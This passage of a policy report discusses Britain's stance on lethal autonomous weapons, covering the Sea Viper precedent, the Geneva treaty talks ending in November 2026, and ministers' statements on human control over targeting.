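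Of the four older weapons, Sea Viper is the closest to such a web, because it also links radars, ranking software, officers and missiles. It is still a weak precedent. Sea Viper protects one area around one ship, its officers in the Red Sea knew which ships they were there to protect, and a named officer ordered the launch described in most detail. A web that covers land and sea could pass a target from a drone to a headquarters to a gun battery, with a different person responsible at each stage. If HMS Diamond sets any precedent here, it is that a named person approves each target and has minutes rather than seconds to question it.

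The government's Defence Investment Plan allocates over $6.6 billion to autonomous systems by 2030, according to Cole and Wilkinson. They want mandatory testing and more openness about how Britain uses such systems, and they point to the dangers of moving fast. In July 2026 a fully autonomous Russian drone killed three Ukrainian civilians, reportedly the first documented civilian deaths in Ukraine caused by a weapon with no human involvement. That February the UK government had begun a review of its rules on uncrewed and autonomous systems in defence, which it said must be "updated to be fit for the current era of threat".

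Britain has backed the Geneva talks under the conventional weapons treaty without pressing for a binding result. In a working paper for the November 2025 meeting, the UK Government (2025) called the draft text the best opportunity for the group to fulfil its mandate. But Article 36's *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree* records that Britain did not join the 42 states, among them France, Germany and 12 other NATO members, that declared the draft ready for formal negotiation. When the Foreign Office minister Stephen Doughty was asked that month whether the government supported treaty negotiations in 2027, he replied that the existing forum was the appropriate one, according to Parallel Parliament.

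The decisive conference ended on 21 November 2026. Russian objections blocked a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty, which more than 100 states had pushed for. Member states settled for a promise to "elaborate by consensus" an instrument by about 2028, which need not be legally binding. This account comes from Banner and Backbone's *This Week in Palantalk* (2026), a newsletter that draws on press reports. It also reports that two EU diplomats told Politico that Britain was among the states resisting a binding treaty. The claim is second-hand and anonymous, but it fits Britain's earlier reluctance.

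Soon afterwards Pollard, by then minister for defence readiness and industry, told Parliament that Britain had joined the consensus, that people must remain responsible and accountable for decisions on the use of force, and that weapons that detect, select and engage targets must have human involvement. UA.News' *Britain backs UN document on autonomous weapons development* summarises his answer from a British report. He also said that autonomous weapons could help forces operate in "contested and access-denied environments". These are the places where an enemy is most likely to cut the communications link needed for human approval. The standard allows limits set in advance to replace that approval there, but Pollard, as reported, did not say how tight they would have to be.

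Drone Wars UK's *UK Military Drone and AI Programmes* (2026) reports that over the summer, between the two statements, Andy Burnham replaced Sir Keir Starmer as prime minister. It also reports that John Healey resigned as defence secretary and that Wes Streeting soon replaced Healey's successor. Pollard's restatement therefore shows that the new government kept the 2022 standard, but not that it rejected Carns's argument from existing missiles, because the reported answer mentions neither the argument nor any weapon by name.

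The UK may have to give a more specific answer in the talks that follow. The parties will consider how humanitarian law applies to these weapons, whether it needs further development, and what legal form the instrument should take, possibly a binding protocol. The description they adopted in September already appears to cover Phalanx in automatic mode. If British diplomats want an exemption for such guns, they will have to specify which features justify it: use at sea, the speed of the target, the absence of people on board the target, or the crew at the console. Newer weapons could then qualify for the exemption without having the features the diplomats left out.
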